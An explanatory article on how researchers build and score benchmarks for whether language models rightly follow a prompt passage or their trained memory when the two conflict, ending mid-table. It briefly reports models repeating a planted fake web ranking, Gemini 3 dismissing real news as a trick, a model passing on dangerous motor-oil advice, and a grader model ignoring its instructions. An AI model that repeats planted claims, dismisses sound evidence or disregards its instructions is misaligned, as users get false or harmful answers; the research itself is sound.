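# Benchmarks and metrics for appropriate reliance in knowledge conflicts

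## Knowledge conflicts and reliance: the basic notions

A language model can answer a factual question using what it learned in training and the text in its prompt. A knowledge conflict occurs when these two sources support different answers. Researchers build benchmarks from such conflicts to test which source a model follows and whether that choice is justified. This matters in practice because chatbots and search tools often base their answers on web documents, some of which are newer than the model's training data and some of which are false.

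*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War. Given a passage in which the country declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, the model answers "Germany." The researchers then replace "Germany" with "Taiwan" and leave the rest of the passage unchanged, but the model still answers "Germany."

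Longpre and colleagues counted it as a failure when a model repeated a memorized answer instead of using the altered document, though many readers would approve. They were studying systems that are supposed to answer from a document, and a system that ignores an altered document may also ignore one that reports a real and recent change. Test builders have made different choices about whether Germany, the memorized answer, or Taiwan, the answer in the altered document, should count as right.

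### Two sources of knowledge

Parametric knowledge, informally called "memory", is what a model learned in training and can state without seeing a document. It is named after the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Contextual knowledge is the information a model gets from a passage, a tool result or a user message in the prompt.

Much contextual knowledge arrives through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds texts relevant to the question, in a document collection or on the web, and adds them to the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, that this makes conflicts unavoidable, because the model's memory stays fixed while the documents keep changing.

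The survey names two main causes of conflict between a passage and a model's memory. One is time, since facts can change after the model's training data ends. The other is misinformation, which may reach the model by accident or because somebody planted it in a web page or a conversation. The model should follow the passage when its memory is out of date, and its memory when the passage is false. The contradiction looks the same in both cases, so any fixed rule, such as "always follow the document" or "never give up what you know", will go wrong in one of them.

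In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) describes her group's comparison of artificial datasets with DRUID, a collection of claims paired with evidence from real web sources. Knowledge conflicts were rare in the real evidence, and the artificial datasets exaggerated their effect. A conflict benchmark is therefore best read as a stress test, and a model's failure rate on it does not estimate how often the model will fail on users' questions.

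### Three kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues classify knowledge conflicts by where the conflicting information comes from, and papers from 2026 such as *Memory vs. Context?* still use their classification.

- **Passage against memory** (context-memory conflict): a text in the prompt contradicts what the model learned, as in the Taiwan example.
- **Passage against passage** (inter-context conflict): two texts in the same prompt contradict each other, as when two search results give different dates for one event.
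- **Memory against itself** (intra-memory conflict): the model gives different answers to different wordings of one question, with no document involved.

A growing literature studies conflicts between passages. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) introduced a dataset of 5,781 samples covering six types of conflict, including outdated information, ambiguity and differences of perspective. The seven models it tested still fell short, and they tended to favor evidence that came earlier in the prompt. Far fewer researchers have studied conflicts within a model's memory, which arise mainly because the training data contain contradictions. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies on them.

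The subject here is conflict between a passage and a model's memory, the kind that researchers have studied most. The other two kinds still matter when testing for it, because they can make a test item invalid. If a model answering from memory says Germany for one wording of the question and Austria-Hungary for another, it has no settled answer for the passage to contradict. If the prompt contains two passages that disagree, the model might change its answer as much because of their order as because of their content.

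### The parts of a test item

A test item has four parts: a question, a closed-book answer, a passage, and an answer with passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example question "Who directed *The Dark Knight*?" The tester first asks the question alone to get the closed-book answer, which for most current models will be Christopher Nolan. To create a conflict, the passage must support a different answer; it might credit the film to Ridley Scott. The tester then asks the question again with the passage in the prompt and records the answer with passage.

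That last answer may match the model's memory (Nolan), the passage (Scott), or neither. Longpre and colleagues labeled these outcomes Original, Substitute and Other, and most later scoring builds on some version of this split.

The third outcome, "other", covers several kinds of answer. In one item, the altered passage gives the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile". A model that had earlier translated the phrase correctly as "the crazy chicken" then answered "the oiled bird". The researchers sampled 40 "other" answers from items where they had replaced the original name, date or number with another of the same type. Nineteen were inventions that appeared nowhere in the passage. With today's conversational models, the category would also include replies that point out the disagreement and decline to choose, which may be the best reply available. A tester who drops the category therefore discards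 careful answers along with confused ones.

The closed-book answer shows whether a passage conflicts with what the model knows. Longpre and colleagues did not use one. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage, but a model can do that by reading well, without having the answer in memory. If a model has never learned who directed an obscure film, a passage naming the wrong director contradicts nothing it knows, and a model that repeats the name has only filled a gap. Xu and colleagues note that conflicts depend on what the particular model knows, so a tester has to select items that fit the model under test. The same dataset can contain thousands of conflicts for one model and far fewer for another.

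A change between the two answers also doesn't prove that the passage's content caused the change. *Three Regimes* cites 2024 work by Cheng and colleagues in which the added text had nothing to do with the question, as if a passage on medieval poetry came before the question about *The Dark Knight*. Across six models and three domains of knowledge, the models dropped the answer they had learned in over 60 percent of such cases. Some of the changes recorded in a conflict test may therefore come from this general effect of adding text.

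Results on these items have changed a good deal since 2021. Longpre and colleagues tested systems built on T5, a Google model, which they trained further to answer questions from passages. The version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the passage's answer more than half the time. The version trained on news questions gave the original answer instead in up to 75 percent of cases. The worry then was that models would ignore the passage, but by 2026 that worry had largely reversed. *Three Regimes* found that four of five models followed a single conflicting passage between 94 and 100 percent of the time, at both low and high tiers of certainty, when nothing in the prompt cued the competing answer. The two experiments used different kinds of model and different passages, so their figures do not establish a trend, but they are reason enough not to quote the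 2021 result as a description of current systems.

### Reliance, and when it is appropriate

A model relies on a source when that source determines its answer. Reliance in this sense is a behavior, which testers infer mainly by comparing the model's closed-book answer, given without the source, with its answer after reading the source. Appropriate reliance means relying on a source when, and only when, the support for that source warrants it.

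The second term comes from research on people and machines. Much of its vocabulary comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on how operators use automation. They called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", which they attributed largely to false alarms. Lee and See adopted both terms in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation: Designing for appropriate reliance*, and gave examples of each. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See also distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. This distinction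 suits language models because a tester can observe a model's answers without settling whether it has attitudes.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) observed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that Lee and See illustrated inappropriate reliance but did not explicitly define appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues' own proposal starts from a three-step sequence in which a person decides alone, receives advice from an AI system, and then decides again. They set aside cases in which the advice agrees with the first decision, because nobody can tell whose judgment the person was using. When the advice and the first decision differ and one of them is right, four outcomes are possible. The sequence closely matches a conflict item, with the language model in place of the person and the passage in place of the advice.

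| First answer | Advice or passage | Final answer | Name in research on AI advice | In a knowledge conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance | Memory rightly wins |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Over-reliance | Passage wrongly wins |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance | Memory wrongly wins |
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct AI reliance | Passage rightly wins |

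Schemmer and colleagues tried the scheme on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Participants who started with the right answer and received wrong advice kept their answer in about 72 percent of cases. Those who started with the wrong answer and received correct advice followed it in only about 30 percent. When the system also highlighted the words behind its classification, the rate of following correct advice rose to about 39 percent, while the rate of resisting wrong advice hardly changed. A single rate of agreement with the AI would have shown that people followed the advice somewhat more often, but not that the increase came in cases where the advice was correct.

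Researchers have not since agreed on one definition. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten assessed only whether people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, ten took the person's first decision into account, as Schemmer and colleagues do, and two assessed whether the technology's influence had helped or harmed. Work on language models now also uses the term "reliance". *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes research that treats a model's reliance on retrieved text as a quantity to control, with the aim that the model should trust the text when this is warranted.

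Reliance can be warranted even when it leads to a wrong answer. The table grades each result by whether the advice was right. But a model that follows a detailed, well-sourced passage that turns out to be mistaken, or rejects an anonymous rumor that turns out to be true, has relied appropriately under the definition used here. Schemmer and colleagues discuss a similar problem with errors that follow no pattern. If nothing distinguishes an adviser's bad advice from its good advice, a person can do no better than always follow the adviser or always follow their own judgment, whichever is more accurate on average, and some of their answers will be wrong. Correctness is easier to score than warrant, and over many items the two will usually agree, provided that the items contain cues from which a careful reader could tell a good passage from a bad one.

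### Gullibility and stubbornness

A model can fail at appropriate reliance in two ways. A gullible model gives a passage more weight than the support for it warrants, while a stubborn model keeps relying on its memory when the passage gives good reason not to.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described publishing an article on his own little-visited website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The article cited a South Dakota contest that he had made up and ranked him first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked. Gizmodo found that both later stopped. The models probably had no earlier answer on the subject, so the article did not strictly conflict with their memory. The case does show that a model may repeat a claim with very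 little support when nothing contradicts it.

Google's Gemini 3 showed stubbornness in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), its replies kept giving the year as 2024, when its training data ended. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, but its replies treated them as an attempt to trick it. The current date is one of the worst things for a model to answer from memory, because every model is used after its training data end.

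One model can fail in both ways. Augenstein reports an experiment with DynamicQA, a 2024 dataset that separates facts that never change from facts that change over time or depend on one's point of view. Altered passages changed the answers of models of that period most easily for facts that never change, and least easily for those that change often. This is nearly the opposite of how a model should behave. An average over the whole dataset could make such a model look moderately open to evidence, even though it accepted and resisted new information in the wrong cases.

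A test that can catch this takes five steps, in order. First, the builder fixes the standard, which for the wartime question means deciding whether Germany or Taiwan counts as right, and on what grounds. Second, they record the model's belief, meaning its closed-book answer and some estimate of how firmly it holds that answer. Third, they write or choose a passage that carries a known amount of support. This step must follow the second because the passage has to contradict the model's particular answer. Fourth, they design a score that gives credit for answers that are right by the standard. Fifth, they check the score by working out what a model that repeats every passage would get, and what a model that ignores every passage would get. If either would do well, the score needs changing before anyone runs a real model.

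## Deciding which answer counts as right

In the *Dark Knight* example, the model's memory supports Christopher Nolan as the director, while one unsourced sentence in the prompt supports Ridley Scott. If the model is told to use only the document in its prompt and answers "Ridley Scott", whether it passes depends on which of four standards the benchmark's builder chose.

| Standard | Right answer here | What would change it |
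|---|---|---|
| The passage's answer | Ridley Scott | A different passage |
| The true answer | Christopher Nolan | Nothing in the prompt |
| The answer the instruction calls for | Ridley Scott | An instruction to answer from memory |
| The answer the available support warrants | Christopher Nolan | Much better evidence for Scott |

The same reply passes under two of the standards and fails under the other two. If the instruction had been to answer from memory, the reply would have passed only under the passage standard. A model can therefore pass one benchmark and fail another with the same behavior, even if neither benchmark contains a mistake.

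### The passage's answer and the true answer

Longpre and colleagues graded by the passage when they counted "Taiwan" as right, and many later tests do the same. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model stays faithful to its context even if, in the words of its subtitle, "the Moon is made of marshmallows". *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests that includes FaithEval, describes it as measuring strict adherence to the passage even where the passage is flawed or contradicts common sense. Only some of FaithEval's 4,992 items require the model to follow a false premise, however. In the others, the model should reply "unknown" when the passage doesn't contain the answer, or report the conflict when the context contradicts itself. Grading by the passage continues in *FIDES* (2026), which presents a method for handling knowledge conflicts. In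 one of its conflict cases, memory supports hydrogen, an edited document supports helium, and helium is the faithful answer.

This standard suits questions about a contract. A tenant who asks how much notice a lease requires wants the figure in that lease, and what the model learned about leases in general is mostly a distraction. The standard is also easy to apply, because a benchmark builder who wrote the passage already knows its answer.

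Someone who asks a medical question, such as whether two drugs are safe together, needs the true answer, and a web page helps only if it is correct. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses truth as its standard, whether or not the passage is accurate. Benchmark builders who choose this standard must establish the truth, which can be hard when facts change or reference works disagree.

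The choice of which answer counts as right affects training as well as grading. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, report that methods for making models more factually accurate can make them less faithful to the text they are given. A developer who tracked only factual accuracy would miss that loss.

### The answer the instruction calls for

A user can settle which answer counts as right by saying which source to use. In a quiz from memory, the model should answer from what it learned in training, even if a text in the prompt contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested how much such an instruction matters by putting 100 questions to five models, each time with the same false sentence in the prompt, and changing only the instruction. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the document's answer essentially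 every time. When told that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer 6 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12 percent, Llama 4 Maverick 51 percent and DeepSeek V3 71 percent. The instruction had a larger effect than any other variable in the study.

Three of these models have a follow rate near 100 percent under one instruction and a much lower rate under the other, and they complied with the instruction in both cases. A follow rate near 100 percent is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

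Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, built a whole test around this standard. They began with questions for which their source datasets held two or more acceptable answers, each with a supporting passage. They asked each model about the competing answers in several wordings, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternative. For each question they then prepared passages of three main types:

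- **Agreeing:** the passage supports the answer the model already believes.
- **Plausibly contradicting:** the passage supports another answer from the source dataset.
- **Implausibly contradicting:** GPT-4o rewrote the passage so that it clashed with common knowledge or logic.

One of their examples concerns the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model's own answer is that a rolling boulder made them, a passage attributing them to Mars's gravity is a plausible contradiction, and a passage attributing them to an alien dance party is an implausible one.

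The researchers used these passages in five tasks. The model had to copy the sentence that answers the question, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, give both its answer from memory and the passage's answer, or answer from two conflicting passages with no instruction about which to prefer. One question asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. Suppose the model would answer "fishing" from memory, while the passage describes residents working in IT, medicine and trading. The memory task then counts "fishing" as right, the passage task counts "IT, medicine, engineering, trading", and the combined task requires both.

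Sun and colleagues tested five small open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Conflict had little effect on copying. On the memory task, where the prompt told the model to ignore everything it was given, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 percent with an agreeing passage, 33.7 percent with a plausible contradiction and 71.8 percent with an implausible one. On the passage task, where answers should have come from the text, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with agreeing passages, so its own knowledge was affecting its answers.

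These figures look much worse than the 6 percent that *Three Regimes* reports for GPT-5.5 under a memory instruction, but the two studies used different models and materials. *Three Regimes* used one bare sentence and warned that the document might be wrong, whereas Sun and colleagues used full passages supporting answers that their source datasets accept. A model that moves towards such an answer has disobeyed the instruction, so the score of 33.7 percent fairly measures how well the model followed it. The score is a poor measure of judgment, though, because the passage may have given the model good reason to change its answer.

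The memory task also grades responses against the model's own closed-book answers, whether or not those are correct. In *Three Regimes*, the five models' closed-book answers were correct only 40 to 62 percent of the time. A model can therefore score perfectly on a test of resisting documents while repeating its own wrong answers.

*Task Matters* made the passage more persuasive by adding a short explanation of why the contradicting answer was correct. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rose from 70.2 to 85.5 percent on the passage task and fell from 25.7 to 4.1 percent on the memory task. Four of the five open-weight models gained on the passage task, and all five lost on the memory task. The explanation pushed Qwen towards the passage in both tasks, but following the passage counts as correct in the passage task and wrong in the memory task. A gain on one such task therefore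 shows only whether a technique moved a model towards the passage or towards its memory, which is not enough to claim that the technique "improves the handling of knowledge conflicts".

A grader can also apply a different standard from the one in its instructions. Many tests use a second language model to mark free-text answers. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a passage on treating toothache at home recommends sandpaper for the decay and motor oil for the pain. The reference answer, following the passage, was simply "yes". The tested model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o, acting as the marker, failed it for being dangerous. The marking prompt had told GPT-4o not to check facts, but it judged the answer by whether it was true anyway. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.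 The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.90. The sample is small, but the researchers considered the problem serious enough to switch the main test to multiple choice for every task except copying.

Many readers will side with the marker, because a reply that recommends motor oil for a tooth should not pass any test of an assistant that patients might use. The mistake is applying a contract lawyer's standard to a medical question. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice of tarot. It should take more care with questions about alternative medicine, where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

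Explicit instructions remove much of the disagreement between standards because they change the question. "According to this document, who directed the film?" is a question about the document, and "Ridley Scott" is a true and well-supported answer to it. The hard cases are prompts that supply a document and ask a question about the world, as search-based chatbots routinely do. For their two-passage task, Sun and colleagues require the model to present both answers as possible, which is sensible when both passages are credible. But when one passage describes an alien dance party, a model can get full marks for a bad answer that gives the party equal standing with the boulder.

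### When good evidence points to a false answer

Scoring answers to questions about the world by whether they are true penalizes warranted reliance on a source that happens to be wrong. Suppose a traveler asks which platform a train leaves from. The model learned platform 4 in training, but the prompt contains the station's live departures page, which lists platform 7. The page is usually right, but today it has a fault and the train leaves from 4. Scoring by truth marks 7 wrong and 4 right, even though answering 4 means ignoring a live official page in favor of older information from training.

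The fourth standard avoids this by counting an answer as right if the support available when the model answered warranted it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend this standard in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, arguing that grading by outcome holds a model responsible for information it could not have used. In its constitution, Anthropic similarly asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, trust in a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and skepticism towards unreliable websites. The standard suits an assistant that searches the web and finds sources of varying quality, and it is built into the definition of appropriate reliance.

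Its weakness is that somebody has to work out what the evidence warrants. Bayes' rule does this exactly when the relevant probabilities are known. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare two answers by dividing the probability of one by the probability of the other:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not shift belief toward either answer. A second copy of the same passage has a ratio close to 1, because anyone can copy a text whether or not it is true. Yet when Sun and colleagues repeated the contradicting passage in the two-passage task, the share of errors in which models gave only that passage's answer rose from 23 to 48 percent.

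Suppose a question has ten options. Before reading anything, the model gives option A a probability of 0.90, option B 0.02 and each of the other eight 0.01. It then reads a source that gives B as the answer. The source is right 80 percent of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong options.

The odds of B against A start at 0.02 / 0.90, or 1 to 45. If B is right, the source names it with probability 0.80. If A is right, the source names B with probability 0.20 / 9, or about 0.022, because it must err and pick B from the nine wrong options. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.80 / 0.022, or 36. Multiplying 1/45 by 36 gives 0.8, so B is now four-fifths as probable as A. The new probability of each option is its starting probability multiplied by the chance that the source would name B if that option were right, divided by the sum of these products over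 all the options.

| | Before | Source right 80% of the time | Source right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 90% | 53% | 20% |
| Option B | 2% | 42% | 78% |
| The other eight together | 8% | 5% | 2% |

With a source that is right 95 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 171 and the odds become 3.8 to 1 in favor of B. The claim's wording is the same, but the warranted answer has changed from A to B. A and B are equally likely when the source is right about 83 percent of the time. In every case, a passage-based score would count B as right, and a score for resisting contradiction would count A.

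A source with an 80 percent record can raise option B's probability from 2 percent to 42 percent because there are nine ways to be wrong, so a mistaken source would seldom choose B. With only two options, the same record would give a likelihood ratio of just 4. The result depends just as much on how the source's errors are distributed. If half of the source's mistakes were B whenever A was right, perhaps because B is a common misconception, the ratio would be 8 for the less reliable source and 38 for the more reliable one. Neither is enough to overcome odds of 45 to 1, so A would remain the best answer even against a source that is right 95 percent of the time. A tester who tells the model how often a source is right, and then has the source endorse the most tempting wrong option, leaves the warranted answer undetermined.

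### How far truth can stand in for warrant

The departures page shows a problem with judging a single answer by whether it is true, but the problem shrinks over many answers. If a model faces 1,000 disagreements like the ten-option example with the 80 percent source and another 1,000 with the 95 percent source, and its starting probabilities are accurate, A is true about 529 times in the first thousand and B about 424 times. In the second thousand, A is true about 205 times and B about 777 times. A model that always keeps A gets roughly 730 of the 2,000 answers right, and one that always switches to B gets about 1,200. A model that keeps A against the weaker source and switches for the stronger one gets about 1,300 right and 700 wrong, and no other policy could score higher with this evidence.

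The true answer tends to be the warranted one when the tester knows how reliable the sources are and the test items reflect that reliability. Many tests make every conflicting passage false. If such a test attributes its passages to experts or reliable reference works, its items no longer reflect how reliable those sources are. A model that ignores every passage then gets the top score, and a model that gives experts the weight they normally deserve fails.

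Making a source truthful in 80 percent of the conflict items would not fix this. A source that is right 80 percent of the time across all questions, including the many where it agrees with the model, is right much less often when it contradicts a model that is 90 percent sure and usually correct. In the example, B was true in only 42 percent of such conflicts. The tester has to generate the source's answers to all the questions at the stated accuracy, and then use the conflicts that arise.

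Even then, grading only the chosen answer doesn't test whether the model's confidence fits the evidence. After seeing the 80 percent source's answer, a model that gives A 53 percent and a model that still gives it 90 percent will both answer A and get the same mark.

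## Finding out what the model believes and presenting the conflict

The ten-option example assumed that the model gave option A a probability of 0.90 and option B 0.02 before it read anything. With a real model, the tester has to measure these probabilities first.

### Asking without the passage

Asking the model once takes the least compute. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave small models openings such as "Paris is the capital of" and treated the continuation as the model's belief. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The result therefore isn't random, but it still depends on how the question is phrased. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, add that choosing the most probable token at each step can produce an answer with a lower overall probability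 than another answer.

A single answer also doesn't show whether the model believes it or is guessing. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 without tools on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research problems. It answered 1,223 of them. When the researchers then asked whether it stood by each answer, it said yes for 58.

The opposite error is to miss beliefs the model holds. The same researchers tried to elicit answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 500 factual questions and recorded no belief for any of them. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, the same model answered 52 percent of 450 bare questions correctly. The question sets differed, but a model that can answer half of one set probably knows some of the answers in the other. The failure to record any beliefs more likely came from the prompt or the method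 of extracting the answers.

Repeated sampling shows how often a model gives an answer and which other answers it gives. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, compared several datasets by asking each multiple-choice question five times, at a setting that lets the answers vary. They kept a question only if all five models answered it correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

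Four right answers out of five are weaker evidence of what a model believes than they seem. A model that is right 60 percent of the time will get at least four right about one time in three. If the question has only two options, as in the researchers' version of the older dataset ConflictQA, a model that picks at random will do so 19 percent of the time. Requiring all five models to pass this test makes it rare for a question to get through by luck, provided the models don't share the same biases. A test of a single model lacks that protection, so it needs more samples or more options.

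Changing the format of the question reveals a different kind of instability. One part of *Accurate but Not Humble* asked models for both a free-form and a multiple-choice answer, and accepted a belief only where the two agreed. The answers agreed on 50 of 100 questions for GPT-5 and on 22 for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model.

Even heavy sampling can miss facts a model has stored. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small 2024 models. They trained a simple classifier to judge candidate answers using the models' internal states. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in the samples. Larger models seem to have a similar problem. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), the strongest models have stored over 95 percent of the facts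 in the paper's benchmark, and their errors come mainly from failures of recall, which depend on surface features of the question.

This makes a changed answer harder to interpret. Suppose a model names the wrong producer for a film because it fails to retrieve the right name, which it has stored. A passage containing the right name may then help the model retrieve it, and the model may switch at once, even if the source is poor. If a similar passage named an unrelated person instead, the model would have to rely on the passage to switch. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a check for such cases that takes little compute. It gives the model the first token of the correct answer, tests whether the model can complete it, and compares the result with those for equally plausible wrong first tokens.

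### Probabilities, stated confidence and popularity

A tester with access to a model's token probabilities can score any candidate answer without waiting for the model to produce it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × …

Multiplying token probabilities penalizes longer answers. An answer of four tokens, each with probability 0.8, scores 0.41, below a one-token answer with probability 0.5. Taking the geometric mean per token reverses the order, with scores of 0.8 and 0.5, but the result is no longer the probability of the answer. Wording also affects the score, since "NYC" and "New York City" split the probability of a single belief. Gekhman and colleagues also used a method called P(True), in which they showed the model a question with a proposed answer,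 asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability of the token "True". In their early trials, this worked much better than asking the model to write down a score.

The evaluation also needs a starting probability for the passage's answer. Tighidet and colleagues used the three answers with the lowest probability as their false answers, to make sure that the model had not learned them in training. Luo and colleagues had a language model pick the wrong option that people would most easily mistake for the truth. A model should respond very differently to the same evidence under these two methods. The source that was right 80 percent of the time raised the probability of option B from 2 percent to 42 percent. Had B started at 0.01 percent, the same source would have left it below half a percent. A model that does not change its answer may be giving the source too little weight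 if B started at 2 percent, but is right if B started at 0.01 percent.

A tester can measure stated confidence without access to the model's probabilities, by asking for a percentage or, as in *Accurate but Not Humble*, asking whether the model stands by its answer. Models differ greatly in how often they do. GPT-5 rejected nearly all its BrowseComp answers, and 51 of the 58 it stood by were wrong. Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, a much smaller model, stood by 955 of its 1,050 answers, and 940 of those 955 were wrong. BrowseComp is unusually hard, so these figures are weak evidence about everyday facts, but they show that a model can be firm about answers it doesn't know. Before using stated percentages as starting probabilities, a tester should check that they match results, so that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right about nine times in ten.

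Some researchers don't query the model and instead use a fact's popularity as a proxy for the model's certainty. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) took 200 questions from PopQA, a dataset of simple questions about people, places and creative works. It labeled the 100 whose subjects had the most Wikipedia page views "high-certainty" and the 100 with the fewest "low-certainty". This proxy is easy to compute and has some basis, since models recall popular facts better. It is also measured outside the model, so the behavior being tested can't affect it. But page views measure the popularity of a question's subject, which can differ from that of the fact being asked about. A film may be famous while hardly anyone writes about its screenwriter. Page views also don't show which answer a given model would offer. Popularity can therefore support a claim about averages over hundreds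 of questions, but it can't establish that a particular passage contradicts a particular belief.

### What a filter removes

Once testers have measured what a model believes, most use the result to discard questions. Longpre and colleagues filtered with the original passage still in the prompt, but later filters leave it out. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, ask two yes/no questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is, and require the model to get both right. A model that always says "no" will fail, but one that guesses at random will still pass a quarter of the time.

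In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, the paper behind ConflictQA, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept answers that a model gave consistently, whether or not they were correct, reasoning that a model's parameters store its mistakes too. They asked each model for an answer and a paragraph of supporting background, and discarded replies of "Unknown". A second model checked that the background supported the answer. Then they showed the tested model its own background and asked again, dropping the question if the answer changed. This happened for 3.9 percent of GPT-4's answers on PopQA and 16.6 percent of those from Vicuna-33B, an open-weight model.

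| Study | A question stays if the model | Can the passage correct the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | answers correctly with the original passage | No |
| Luo and colleagues | is right at least 80 percent of the time without a passage | No |
| Du and colleagues | answers both yes/no questions correctly without a passage | No |
| Xie and colleagues | gives an answer, right or wrong, and keeps it when shown its own background | Yes, in some items |
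| *Accurate but Not Humble*, search tasks | gives a wrong answer and stands by it | The evidence it finds can, in every item |
| *Three Regimes* | (no filter) | No |

The last column matters because a filter for correct answers removes every case in which the model should have changed its answer to match the passage. If a question has one right answer and the model already gives it, any passage that disagrees is false. Only two of the four outcomes in the table of reliance remain, both with a right first answer and a wrong passage, so a model that ignores every passage again gets a perfect score.

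GPT-4 in 2023 answered 50.8 percent of PopQA correctly and 48.7 percent incorrectly, so a correct-only filter would have discarded nearly half the dataset. In one item that Xie and colleagues kept, the model answered from memory that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*. The contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger, so the model should have followed it. On the drug-dosage questions of ClashEval, a dataset that pairs questions with altered documents, *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that closed-book answers were wrong 56 to 58 percent of the time. A model that is wrong this often about dosages should normally rely on the document, but a correct-only filter would test it only on the questions it got right.

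The search tasks in *Accurate but Not Humble*, by contrast, include only cases where the model's firm belief is wrong, so sticking with the first answer is never correct. This is a reasonable way to study whether a model can correct itself, but it cannot test whether a model gives up true beliefs too easily.

Without a filter for correct answers, a benchmark can include items where the model's own answer and the passage are both wrong, so the model should rely on neither. *Three Regimes* had many such items because it used all its questions, including the many that its models got wrong without a passage, and its passages always named a wrong answer. In one condition, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 83.0 percent of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6 percent of those it had got right, for an overall rate of 70.0 percent. Filtering would have made it look considerably more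 resistant. The two rates for GPT-5.5 were 98.3 and 98.2 percent, so filtering would have made almost no difference to its result.

Filters can also distort comparisons between models, because each model is tested on a different set of questions. Xie and colleagues kept 9,544 PopQA items for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. In Du and colleagues' study, the number of questions per model ranged from 383 to more than 30,000, and they dropped the two models with the least knowledge. The questions left for a weak model are probably about well-known facts, so its conflicts may be easier than a strong model's. Luo and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the questions that all their models pass, 86 of 142 in their main dataset. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to questions that even the weakest model can pass.

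Reusing somebody else's filter is worse. Luo and colleagues warn that the "memory answer" stored in ConflictQA reflects GPT-4 as it was when Xie and colleagues built the dataset. If a newer model holds a different belief, the supposedly conflicting passage might agree with it.

It is better to keep every question and use the closed-book results as labels. A tester can then report results separately for questions where the model was right, was wrong, or had no settled answer. The last group is useful because modest evidence should change a weak belief.

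### How the conflict enters the prompt

The same false sentence can have quite different effects depending on the text around it. *Three Regimes* tested this on its 450 PopQA questions under three conditions. In the first, the sentence came before the question. In the second, the prompt began by reminding the model of its closed-book answer ("You said X"). The third was a two-turn conversation in which the model's closed-book answer appeared as its own reply in the first turn. The user then wrote "New source disagrees", gave the false sentence and repeated the question. The figures show how often each model gave the false answer.

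| Model | Sentence alone | Reminder in the same message | Own answer in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
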